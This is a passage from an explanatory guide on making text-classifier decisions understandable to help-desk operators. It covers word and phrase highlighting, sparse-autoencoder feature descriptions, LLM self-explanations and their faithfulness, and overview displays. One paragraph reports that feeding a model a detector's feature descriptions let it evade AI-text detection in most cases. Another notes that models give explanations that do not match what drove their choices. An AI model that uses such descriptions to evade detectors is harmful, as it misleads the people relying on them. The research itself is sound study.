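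Some methods explain a decision by showing an edited version of the text that would receive a different label. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (2021) tested one that also describes what the edit adds or removes. Its 75 participants had backgrounds in data science, engineering and business analytics, so help-desk staff might find such explanations harder to use.

### Letting the user choose the phrases

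Treating "not good" as a single unit removes the problem with the two words. Only two versions are left to compare, the full phrase at 0.9 and the empty text at 0.5, so the phrase gets +0.4. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users make such groups themselves. The user starts from words, sentences or paragraphs and selects any phrase that belongs together. The tool then removes groups in different combinations, asks an LLM ten times about each version, and works out how much each group contributed to the answer. Larger groups also reduce the work, because twenty separate words have more than a million possible combinations and five phrases have only 32.

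In one example, the LLM had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who dislikes raw meat. An explanation that scored whole sentences highlighted the right two but didn't show the reason for the decision. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", and the new explanation showed that the model had identified the decisive facts. The tool also checks each explanation by removing the highest-scoring groups first and charting how quickly the answer changes. On this measure of faithfulness, the score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues concede that the check is partly circular, because the tool uses deletion both to produce the explanation and to test it.

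Six people with machine learning experience and four without tried the tool after watching an instruction video. On a scale from 1 to 7, the novices rated its ease of use 3.0, and the experienced users rated it 5.0. But the novices gave it 6.3 for helping them understand the LLM, slightly more than the experienced users' 5.8. Four experts then compared explanations made with the tool to those from two automatic methods, and preferred the human-made ones 64% of the time. These results are preliminary because so few people took part. The novices' 6.3 is also only their own impression, since nobody tested whether they could predict the model's answers after using the tool.

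An operator who chooses the groups herself can choose misleading ones. If she selects "money back. Best wishes, Dora" as one phrase, it will get a high score, and she will not learn that the signature was responsible. It would be safer for the interface to suggest groups, such as "not" with the word after it, and to keep greetings and signatures separate.

### Features with written descriptions

Classifiers also respond to patterns that are hard to point to in a sentence, such as layout or a habit of phrasing. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that detect AI-written text and explain their decisions using such patterns. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that translates a language model's internal numbers into a long list of features. Nearly all the features are zero for any given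 text, and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

Another language model examined passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of up to 20 words. To check the description, the researchers gave the model only that text and had it estimate how strongly each of 50 documents would activate the feature. They kept the features for which the estimates matched the actual activations well enough. The classifier makes its decision using a simple weighted sum of those features, whereas LIME's sum only approximates a classifier.

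The system can explain a decision by listing the features that contributed most to it, with their descriptions. An interface could also highlight the words that activate them. In a version for academic peer reviews, one feature was "double colons following bolded markdown section headers". It occurred in 11 human-written reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Signs of human authorship included sentences starting with "I", and "seem" or "seems" used to express an opinion. An auditor can use such a list to decide whether the number of colons in a header is a fair reason to accuse someone.

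One version of the detector with readable features scored lower than an ordinary neural detector on texts similar to the training data, with an F1 of 0.91 against 0.98. It scored higher on a separate collection meant to be less familiar, with 0.92 against 0.75.

Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were faithful. They had a language model rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time, then compared the change in the detector's score with the importance the system had assigned that feature. The correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for general texts. In an informal check, about half the descriptions they examined were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. For example, if a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", the description may mention only "Tom". At the help desk, a feature that responds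 to Dora's signature might be described as "polite closing phrases", and an operator might leave it alone because politeness seems harmless.

Good descriptions can also help people evade a classifier. Asking a language model only to make a text sound more human changed the detectors' classification in at most 8.7% of cases. Giving the model the list of active features and three attempts raised this to between 60% and 100%. This is of little concern to a help desk, but a moderation team would need to consider who can see the descriptions.

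### How people misread highlighting

Even a faithful explanation fails if people misunderstand the display. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 short English reviews, with the words in different shades of red. The workers rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so a word's meaning or length could not be linked to its true importance. If people relied only on the colours, nothing else about the word should have affected their ratings.

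Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings, but they also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. People rated the same word as less important in a longer sentence, perhaps because they judged each shade against the others. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 reviews. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings whatever their colour, which suggests that people were also rating by their own view of what should matter. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why punctuation would be important.

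A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and repeated exposure. In a third, with 60 people and scores from a real explanation method, word length mattered again, but sentence length and repeated exposure had no significant effect. The bias against short words and punctuation is a problem for operators because accidental clues are often punctuation or short words such as "Dora".

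The third study also tried two corrections. One replaced the colours with a bar for each word, which removed the effect of word length. Kulesza and colleagues had already used such bars in an email classifier, according to *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). The other correction kept the colours but made them stronger where people were likely to underestimate a word and weaker where they were likely to overestimate it. This removed the rise in ratings over the session, but distorted the effect of word length in a different way. Neither correction helped with most of the other influences. Bars are still the better choice for most interfaces, because they are easy to draw and require no data about how people misread colours.

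How important a highlighted word seems also depends on the shading of the words next to it. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the experiment with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and 100 crowd workers, of whom 64 saw random scores and 36 saw scores from a real method. With random scores, a word of medium shade seemed more important if the word before it was darker and belonged to the same phrase, as "New" does in "New York". A darker neighbour from outside the phrase made the word seem less important. With real scores, neighbours still had an effect, but within phrases the word to the right had more influence, so the exact pattern is unlikely to hold for every display. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score single words at all. This is an argument for scoring phrases instead, but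 they did not test whether that would solve the problem.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also read an explanation correctly but draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this with tables of credit data rather than text. Participants saw an AI model's score for someone applying for a higher credit limit, six facts about that person, and an explanation of the score. All nine interviewees, who had no training in machine learning, could say which facts had counted for or against the applicant. But four also assumed they could tell from this how the score would change if a fact changed. For example, a low number of past loans may have hurt the applicant even if a higher number would be no better.

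Giving people more explanations did not reliably help. When nine people saw three kinds of explanation side by side, they often relied on their favourite and used the others to confirm what they already thought. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chat assistant that first tells the user why the current explanation can't answer their question, then shows one that can.

They tested it online with 316 people, using two types of explanation. For the type closest to highlighted words, which shows how much each fact contributed to the score, the results were:

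| What participants had | Questions the explanation could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and a short note | 67.6% correct | 28.7% correct |
| Assistant that only pointed out limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Full assistant | 80.4% | 65.7% |

For the questions in the last column, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The assistant was not available during the test, so people had to rely on what they had learned. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since people with an assistant spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. Those with an assistant had also heard repeatedly that the explanation had limits, which may have encouraged them to choose "cannot tell". But they also did better on the answerable questions, so they were not just choosing it every time. The difference between the two assistants is harder to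 attribute to practice, because both groups spent similar amounts of time.

Text may make the problem worse, because a customer's message is more complex than six facts in a table. In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), 20 researchers and postgraduates in AI and related fields rated explanations for both kinds of data, and the study concluded that text classifiers were harder to explain clearly. Highlighting "back" in one message doesn't show that the word always points to Refund, or that removing it from the training data would fix the mistake, but an operator could easily assume either.

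### Explanations for professional moderators

Most of these experiments used crowd workers or specialists. *Explainability and Hate Speech* surveyed 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat and timed them as they judged whether posts broke the platform's rules on hate speech. Each moderator reviewed 2,400 posts, a third without an explanation, a third with the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with a structured explanation that marked the relevant words and labelled their role, such as the target or a dehumanising comparison.

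Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds per post (7.4%), or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Showing the rule made no difference to speed. Moderators often ignored these generic explanations, and 12% said they never looked at them. 84% preferred the structured explanations.

Moderators varied widely around the average. With structured explanations, nine of the 25 became significantly faster, 13 did not change and three became slower. All three who became slower had started with structured explanations, so they may still have been getting used to the unfamiliar posts. Accuracy stayed about the same, even on hateful posts with a wrong explanation.

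People wrote the structured explanations, because the best published model for producing them had an F1 of only about 0.53 at the time and the researchers feared that its errors would hide any benefit. The researchers deliberately made 10% of the explanations wrong and added another 10% of posts that broke no rule. The study therefore shows what good explanations can do for people who know the rules by heart. New moderators might gain more from them or be more easily misled by the wrong ones. The moderators were also judging posts, not repairing a classifier, so the time they saved is weak evidence about maintenance.

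### Choosing a display

For most operators, a short list of words or phrases with bars is a sensible start. The list should include punctuation and signatures, even though they look untidy, because leaving them out would hide the faults an operator most needs to see. When two labels have similar scores, the display should compare them. It should also show the explanation's simple sum beside the classifier's actual score, perhaps as a plain warning that the explanation fits poorly.

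The most useful addition is probably a box where the operator can edit the message and see the new scores. She can delete "Best wishes, Dora" and see whether the label changes. This works with any classifier and takes one classifier call per edit instead of thousands. Edited messages can read unnaturally, so she should also try a natural rewording before concluding anything. Notes about what the display can't show, such as "To see whether this word matters elsewhere, search other messages", belong next to the questions they concern, not in a help page. An LLM's own written reasons can appear beside the bars, but they need separate checking.

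Several warning signs are visible without any knowledge of machine learning:

| What the operator notices | What may be wrong | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The same message gets different highlights each time | The method used too few copies | Ask a developer to increase the number |
| Deleting the top word barely changes the score | Another word gives the same clue, or the explanation is not faithful | Delete the top few words together |
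| "Not" is highlighted but the word after it is not | The two words work together | Treat them as one phrase |
| Names, greetings or punctuation rank highly | The classifier has learned an accidental clue | Test other messages with and without them |
| Two competing labels have the same top words | The display explains each label but not the choice | Show the difference between the lists |
| Colleagues give different reasons for the same highlights | They are filling in reasons of their own | Ask each to predict the label after an edit, then check |

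## Explaining one decision in written sentences

An LLM classifier can explain a label in an ordinary sentence, such as "Refund, because the customer asks for her money back." Researchers call this a self-explanation. It is easier to read than a row of coloured words, and it can express things that word scores can't, such as one fact mattering only because of another. But the LLM generates the explanation like any other text, with no guarantee that it describes what led to the label.

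### Before the label or after it

An LLM writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each one depends on everything before it. The prompt determines whether the label or the reason comes first.

If the LLM writes the label before the reason, the reason cannot have influenced the label. The LLM continues a text that already contains the message and the label, and writes a reason that fits both. If it filed Dora's login problem under Refund because of her signature, the reason might still read "The customer cannot use her account and probably wants her money back."

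A reason written before the label can affect the label, but it may still leave out something that influenced the decision. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers added phrases such as "I think the answer is (A)" to a question. The phrases swayed the models' answers, but the written reasoning often did not reflect this.

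Having a model write its reason before the label can also make the labels less accurate. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) describes models trained to write a reason before predicting a disease from a patient's record. The reasons in the training data came from a generator that already had the correct answer. In use, the models had to write their own reasons without the answer, and a misleading reason could lead to a wrong prediction. Accuracy fell, then recovered when the same reasons came after the prediction. These models were trained to give reasons first, and prompting a model to do so may have a different effect, but anyone who adds "explain first" to a prompt should measure accuracy again.

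### Using a reason to predict the next label

One way to judge a reason without looking inside the model is to check whether it helps an observer predict the model's other labels. If the customer's request for money decided the label, a similar message without that request should probably get a different label. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a measure called normalized simulatability gain (NSG).

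A model labels a case and explains its label. A second model, the predictor, sees the case, the label and a similar case, and predicts how the first model will label the similar one. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. NSG is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor gets 80 of 100 labels right without explanations and 85 with them. It gained 5 of a possible 20, so NSG is 5 / 20 = 25%. If the explanations had misled it and its score had dropped to 76, NSG would be −20%.

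Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They used 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results of five predictors. Most cases were short descriptions of people, such as heart patients and employees, written from rows in tables. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two facts. NSG was positive for every model, from 11.0% to 36.5%, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 more correct predictions per 100.

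Most of this benefit came from information that another capable model could also have supplied. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanations with ones from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They take the difference as evidence that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders lack, which seems right.

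Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare them to see that the stated principle did not decide the choice.

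The average also combines very different results across subjects, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. A help desk's own figure might fall outside this range, because customers' messages don't come as a short list of facts.

### What a predictor model can stand in for

Researchers can run a predictor model on thousands of explanations to test whether they contain information that helps to predict labels, but this does not show whether a person would notice that information, interpret it correctly or become too confident after reading it.

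Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers and an LLM to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When the volunteers saw GPT-4's explanations of related answers, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which would be an NSG of about 5%. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The LLM's predictions matched the volunteers' on about 60% of the same items, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. The questions and the model differed from those of Mayne and colleagues, so the 5% is not directly comparable with their range. Still, operators may not gain as much from an explanation as a predictor model does.

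The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the next question. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter. So "Refund, because she asks for money and not a replacement" is more useful to an operator than "Refund, because she is unhappy with her purchase," because the operator can test the first explanation on the next message.

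### The case against self-explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that LLMs' self-explanations are highly plausible but "questionably faithful", for three reasons. An LLM has no access to the process that produced its answer. Asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain. LLMs also tend to agree with users and make things up, so they can produce a coherent justification for a wrong answer.

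They also argue that the usual tests of faithfulness, which change or delete part of a text, do not suit LLMs. These tests depend on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified in 2020. The study by Mayne and colleagues is a useful test of how far the objections reach:

| Assumption | Objection | Bearing on the NSG results |
|---|---|---|
| Models give the same answers only if they reason in the same way | An LLM can answer the same question differently each time | For two models, perfect knowledge of their most likely answers would give an NSG of 78% and 91%. The explanations reached about 35%, so randomness accounts for the smaller part of the shortfall. |
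| Similar texts get similar answers only if the reasoning is similar | Removing a comma can change an answer | The results held with differently worded prompts, but the cases differed in clear facts, not punctuation. |
| Each part of a text contributes separately | An LLM may fall back on general knowledge, and can still name a sentiment after every emotional word is gone | The study compared real cases instead of deleting words, and up to two facts changed together. |

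The objections therefore count more against deletion tests than against NSG. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite Mayne and colleagues but set this kind of prediction test aside in a footnote, so they do not address its results. Their claim that LLMs have no access to their own decisions also looks too strong, because a model's own explanations have a small advantage over another model's.

Their doubt about faithfulness still applies, though less strongly. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, an explanation can be useful without being faithful, so a high NSG does not show that the explanation identifies the cause an operator would need to fix.

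Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by whether they help people act. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so explanations still need some test of faithfulness. The problem they raise about changed decisions is simpler to fix, because the interface can use the same prompt throughout. If it instead runs a message again with a longer prompt whenever the operator clicks "Why?", it may explain a decision that the classifier never made.

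### How reasons for right and wrong labels differ

In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had the LLM DeepSeek-R1 label about 100,000 texts and explain its labels. A simple classifier that weighs individual words, trained on the same kinds of text, identified up to five words in each text that counted most for a label and up to five that counted most against it. Patil then checked how many of these words appeared in the LLM's explanation.

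| Texts | Supporting words mentioned, right / wrong labels | Contradicting words mentioned, right / wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of people, firms, films and so on | 52% / 30% | 12% / 21% |
| News | 53% / 47% | 15% / 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% / 21% | 13% / 20% |

Explanations of wrong labels were thus more likely to mention misleading words that were actually in the text. Those words can also affect the LLM's labels. On the news texts, it labelled 87.7% correctly after the contradicting words were removed, compared with 85.4% after random deletions. An operator who finds a wrong label could start by looking at the words its explanation cites.

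The pattern may be less surprising than it looks. Patil sometimes describes words as supporting or contradicting the LLM's label, and sometimes the simple classifier's label. If the simple classifier's label is meant, then when the LLM is wrong and the simple classifier is right, some "contradicting" words will favour the LLM's label, and an explanation of that label would naturally mention them. The differences are also averages, and explanations of correct labels contain contradicting words too, so finding one does not prove that a label is wrong.

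### Training models to explain themselves

Doi and colleagues tried to train models to explain their labels more faithfully. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the model's probability for its label fell. They trained two versions of Tulu 2, an openly available LLM, to name the word with the largest effect. They trained other versions to blank out that word or to replace it so that the label would change. An explanation counted as faithful if the edit it implied changed the label.

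When classifying the sentiment of short posts, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming a word and from 30.3% to 59.5% for rewriting the text. Training on one explanation style often improved the others, and training to name words in one task brought smaller gains in two others. When the model was allowed to name several words, its pass rate rose from 23.4% to 43.5%, although it had been trained to name only one.

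These are improvements, but most of the one-word explanations still failed. One likely reason is that many labels don't depend on a single word, since even the training examples passed only about 30% of the time. On news topics, the larger model's accuracy also fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after it learned to name words. Doi and colleagues did not test whether the new explanations helped people.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their behaviour, a narrower task than explaining that behaviour. The models' predictions also improved on new kinds of prompt, while training models to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. But the researchers note that anyone who can use the model can make the edit and see what happens. In one of their cases, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece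 of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30.

### Asking follow-up questions

Operators often have another question after reading a single reason for a decision. *InterroLang* (2023) describes an early question-and-answer interface for text classifiers. The user types a question, and the program matches it to one of a fixed set of operations, which include listing important words, finding similar training examples, summarising the classifier's mistakes and giving a written reason. On questions from the study's participants, the best matching method was right 79% to 84% of the time, so some users would have received an answer to a different question.

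Ten students of computer science and computational linguistics rated written reasons helpful 62.5% of the time and highlighted words helpful 42% of the time. However, a separate language model wrote the reasons, so they were not the classifier's own account of its decisions. In a small prediction test, six people, four of them study authors, guessed the classifier's hidden label correctly 95% of the time after reading the written reasons. The reasons may have given the answer away, because a sentence explaining why a post is insulting also reveals its label.

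More recent work uses conversation to present evidence from other methods. Xuan and colleagues built a chat assistant that chooses an explanation to suit the user's question, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* presents ways to base written explanations on highlighted words. Herrewijnen and colleagues also favour using LLMs to put technical results into plain language, but warn that the LLMs may leave things out or invent causes. They recommend fixed output formats and a separate check. At the help desk, an LLM could turn LIME's scores into "The signature raised the score for Refund by 0.30", and ordinary software could check that number against LIME's output.

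### Checking a written reason

An operator can test a reason without understanding the LLM's internals. The following checks adapt methods from the studies above, but nobody has tested them together at a help desk.

1. **Ask for the exact passage.** The prompt should require the LLM to copy the words on which the label depends. The interface can search the message for them and reject a quotation that isn't there. A real quotation shows only that the passage exists, and does not prove that it mattered.
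2. **Delete it and classify again.** Run the original message several times first, to see how stable its label is. Then replace the passage with a neutral placeholder and run the new version equally often. A label that survives may rest on another clue, such as Dora's signature, or on the LLM's general knowledge.
3. **Show a reason against the label.** For a close decision, ask for the best argument for the runner-up as well. The operator can then compare the two with the message.

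The evidence for the third check comes from exam problems, not text classification. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and each group had 25 people.

| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
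|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and a reason for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People found the one-sided reasons most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them. With reasons on both sides, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. Another group saw summaries of the AI's reasoning, which had a similar but weaker effect. That group accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones.

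Operators usually know more about their messages than these participants knew about the exam problems. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% of the time with reasons for and against. There were few such judgements, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Still, the interface could let the operator choose a label first, then offer reasons for and against only when she is unsure or disagrees with the classifier.

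## Showing how the classifier behaves across many texts

An operator can check the explanation of one label thoroughly and still not know how often the classifier makes the same mistake. Suppose the shop adds a Gift card topic and tests the classifier on 1,000 messages, 20 of them about gift cards. The classifier gets all 20 wrong, along with 30 of the other 980, so its accuracy is 95%. An operator who opens 20 of the messages at random and reads a perfect explanation of each label still has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none about gift cards.

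A help-desk classifier can also do well overall but fail on particular topics. *iGAiVA* (Jin, Carrasco-Revilla and Chen, 2024) describes a classifier that the company Inetum built from 39,100 IT support tickets in 15 topics. It labelled 82% of the test tickets correctly, but recognised only eight of the 45 about humanitarian aid for Ukraine. Not all small topics failed. One about programming errors, with 94 test tickets, reached 93%. To find the failing topics, an operator needs an overview, which is a display of how the classifier behaves across many texts.

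### Tables of confused labels

A confusion table, or confusion matrix, has a row for each correct topic and a column for each topic the classifier assigned. The software runs the classifier on the test set and counts each message in the matching cell. The shop's table might look like this:

| Correct topic | Delivery | Refund | Payment | Login | Gift card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 412 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
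| Refund | 7 | 248 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment | 1 | 5 | 172 | 2 | 0 |
| Login | 0 | 0 | 2 | 118 | 0 |
| Gift card | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The correct labels lie on the diagonal. The bottom row shows that the classifier labeled most gift-card messages as Payment, and the empty last column shows that it never assigns the new topic. Precision and recall would show that the classifier fails on Gift card, but not which labels it gives those messages instead.

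Colour can hide the problem again if the interface shades cells by count, because the 17 looks almost blank beside the 412. Shading by share of the row makes the 17 stand out at 85%, but it also highlights a single mistake in a topic with two messages. Printing "17 of 20" avoids both problems. The table also treats the test set's labels as correct, so if a colleague filed some messages under the wrong topic, the classifier's right answers for those messages will look like mistakes.

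With 77 topics, the grid has 5,929 cells, most of them empty or nearly so. SemLa, the tool that Battogtokh and colleagues designed for classifiers with many labels, lists the confused pairs instead and lets the user sort them by frequency. DeepNLPVis, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) present in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, keeps the grid but lets the user pick two labels to examine. It then rescales their scores, p and q, so that only those two count:

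s = p / (p + q)

This makes the pair easier to compare, but can make a weak score look strong. If a message scores 0.04 for Refund, 0.01 for Payment and 0.90 for Delivery, s is 0.8 in favour of Refund, even though Refund's original score is very low. An operator would need to see the original scores as well.

### Lists of telling words

A confusion table shows which labels the classifier confuses, and a list of each label's most influential words may suggest why. For a classifier that assigns each word a weight, the software can list the words with the largest weights. For a neural network, it can calculate the influence of every word in every test message and add up the results for each label.

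*What Does My Classifier Learn?* (Winkler and Vogelsang, 2017) ranks the words that a small neural network associated with each category across many texts. When the network sorted questions by the kind of answer they asked for, the list for numbers began with "how", "many" and "when", as one would hope, but the list for positive film reviews began with "that", "is", "of" and "a", and "best" came ninth.

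Adding up influence favours common words. If "of" appears 2,000 times in the shop's messages and contributes 0.004 each time, its total is 8. "Refund", with 60 appearances at 0.10, reaches only 6. Li and colleagues reduce this effect by multiplying a word's average contribution by the logarithm of its frequency:

importance = log(frequency + 1) × average contribution

"Of" now scores about 0.03 and "refund" about 0.41. If "Dora" appears 30 times and contributes 0.15 each time, it scores 0.52, higher than both, whereas simple addition would have ranked it last. Whether the operator ever sees an accidental clue like "Dora" can therefore depend on the formula.

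A list also separates words from their context. An expert using DeepNLPVis was surprised that "care" counted towards negative film reviews, until he saw it in phrases such as "who cares" and "nobody cares". Selecting a word in a list should therefore open the messages that contain it. Jin and colleagues split one topic's messages into two groups, such as those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and draw a word cloud for each. Words that are equally common in both groups are unlikely to explain the mistakes.

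Winkler and Vogelsang put their highlighting into a tool for engineers who write car specifications and must label each sentence as a binding requirement or background information. The tool warns them when its classification differs from theirs and highlights the words responsible. For example, if an engineer labels "The wiper must stop when the door opens" as information, the tool might highlight "must". Without any knowledge of machine learning, she can then reword the sentence, ask her colleagues whether they all apply the labels in the same way, or mark the warning as wrong so that the network can learn from it.

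To test the highlights, Winkler and Vogelsang chose the words they thought should matter in each test text and compared them with the highlighted words. The two sets matched exactly for 57% of the specification sentences and 32% of the film reviews. Matches were much rarer when the network's label was wrong, which they treat as a failure of the display. But the comparison measures only how plausible the highlights are. If a classifier mislabels a text because of unexpected words, a faithful display should highlight those words.

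### Texts that share an explanation

A display can group texts that apparently received their label for the same reason, instead of counting single words. *Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations* (Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues, 2017) describes Rivelo, a tool that does this. Rivelo removes words from each text until its label changes, starting with the word whose removal moves the score furthest towards the other label. The removed words become the explanation, and texts with the same explanation form a group. Users can sort the words by how many explanations contain them or how many errors they are involved in, then open the corresponding texts.

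The designers tried Rivelo on a classifier that predicted whether Yelp reviews of doctors were positive. "Friendly" and "recommend" were important, as expected, but so was "Dr." The designers read the reviews and concluded that satisfied patients tended to name their doctor ("Dr." and a surname), while dissatisfied ones wrote "the doctor". This pattern failed on complaints such as "Dr. is very nice but the staff is rude". At the help desk, a line reading "Dora: 34 messages, all labelled Refund, 5 wrong" would let someone who suspected a problem from one message see how many messages it affected.

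The groups can make a word seem more or less important than it is. If Dora also asks for her money back, the program may have to remove "money" as well as "Dora" to change the label, which puts her message in a different group. Selecting "Dora" helps by bringing together every combination that contains her name. Rivelo also found no sufficiently short explanation for about 23% of the test reviews, so those reviews appeared in no group. Messages with many clues for the same label are probably the most likely to be left out, because the program has to remove many words to change the label. Rivelo handles only two labels, and preparing the explanations took about three hours, so a help desk could not use it without changes.

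### Maps of similar texts

Some overviews show each message as a dot on a map and place similar messages close together. The user can look for kinds of message that nobody has named yet, or for areas where the classifier makes many mistakes. An embedding model first turns each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. A second program then reduces each list, which often contains hundreds of numbers, to the two that set the dot's position.

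Flattening cannot preserve all the differences between messages. At most three dots on a page can all be the same distance from one another, but hundreds of messages may be about equally different. The two most common flattening methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed mainly to keep close neighbours together.

For each message i, t-SNE turns its distance d from every other message into a share of closeness. The share that goes to message j is:

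share(j) = exp(−d²ij / 2σ²) / Σk exp(−d²ik / 2σ²)

The shares add up to 1. The value σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and the program adjusts it so that every message has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The program calculates similar shares from the positions of the dots, then moves the dots to make the two sets of shares match as closely as it can.

Because t-SNE uses shares, its map can fail to show how far apart the messages really are. Suppose the squared distances from one message to two others are 1 and 9, so the second is three times as far away. If we add 100 to every squared distance, the distances become 10.05 and 10.44, and the second is only 4% further away. But the addition multiplies every term in the formula's numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels out, so t-SNE can draw exactly the same map.

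*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that any map with clear clusters could come from data with strong clusters or with almost none. The order of each message's neighbours is the same in both cases, so a user can learn which messages are most alike but not how alike they are. The paper also proves that t-SNE cannot place one dot far from all the rest. In its experiments, outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters, so the first report of a lamp catching fire could appear among reports of cracked lamps.

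Even researchers misread these maps. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviewed published work and found that people commonly interpreted the distances between clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve them reliably. *Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map pieces of data analysis, gives more specific guidance. It treats close neighbours and cluster membership as reliable, and a wide gap as a sign that two items are unrelated, but not as a measure of how unrelated they are. It gives no meaning to whether a dot is at the top or the left of the map.

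The trust in clusters is probably too high. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers in some datasets change each time the program runs, while some maps fitted to noise stay extremely stable. Drawing a map several times can therefore expose a doubtful cluster but cannot prove that a cluster is real. An operator should also open several messages from the cluster and a few from next to it, and check whether she can name the difference. The interface can help by listing each message's nearest neighbours from the original embeddings, which avoids the flattening.

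A map that groups messages well may still not show how well the classifier can tell them apart. In Inetum's t-SNE map, tickets about account access formed many small clusters and tickets about passwords were widely scattered, yet the classifier recognised 94% of the account access tickets and 89% of the password tickets. Jin and colleagues infer that the classifier had learned useful features that the map did not show. The map may be even less informative if it uses embeddings from a different model, as it would for an LLM classifier that returns only labels.

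### Maps that users rearrange, and maps with captions

Messages can be similar in several ways, and a map may emphasise one that the user doesn't care about. Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, let users rearrange the map by example. The user groups a few texts that belong together, and an LLM describes what they have in common. The LLM then writes similar descriptions for other texts that fit, and the program blends these into the embeddings:

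new embedding = (1 − α) × embedding of the text + α × embedding of the description

With α at 0.75, 120 product reviews grouped by product type after one set of examples, and the same reviews grouped by customer satisfaction after another set.

In the main test, the researchers simulated the choice of examples, without any users, for 112 research papers from four known groups. On the original map, an average of 55% of a paper's ten nearest neighbours came from its own group, and blending raised this to about 65%. The improvement levelled off at around five examples per group. But by then the LLM had written descriptions for about 96% of the remaining papers, so the method comes close to sorting the papers first and then drawing the result. An operator could use such a map to find more messages of a certain kind, but its tidy clusters are not evidence that the classifier can tell those messages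 apart.

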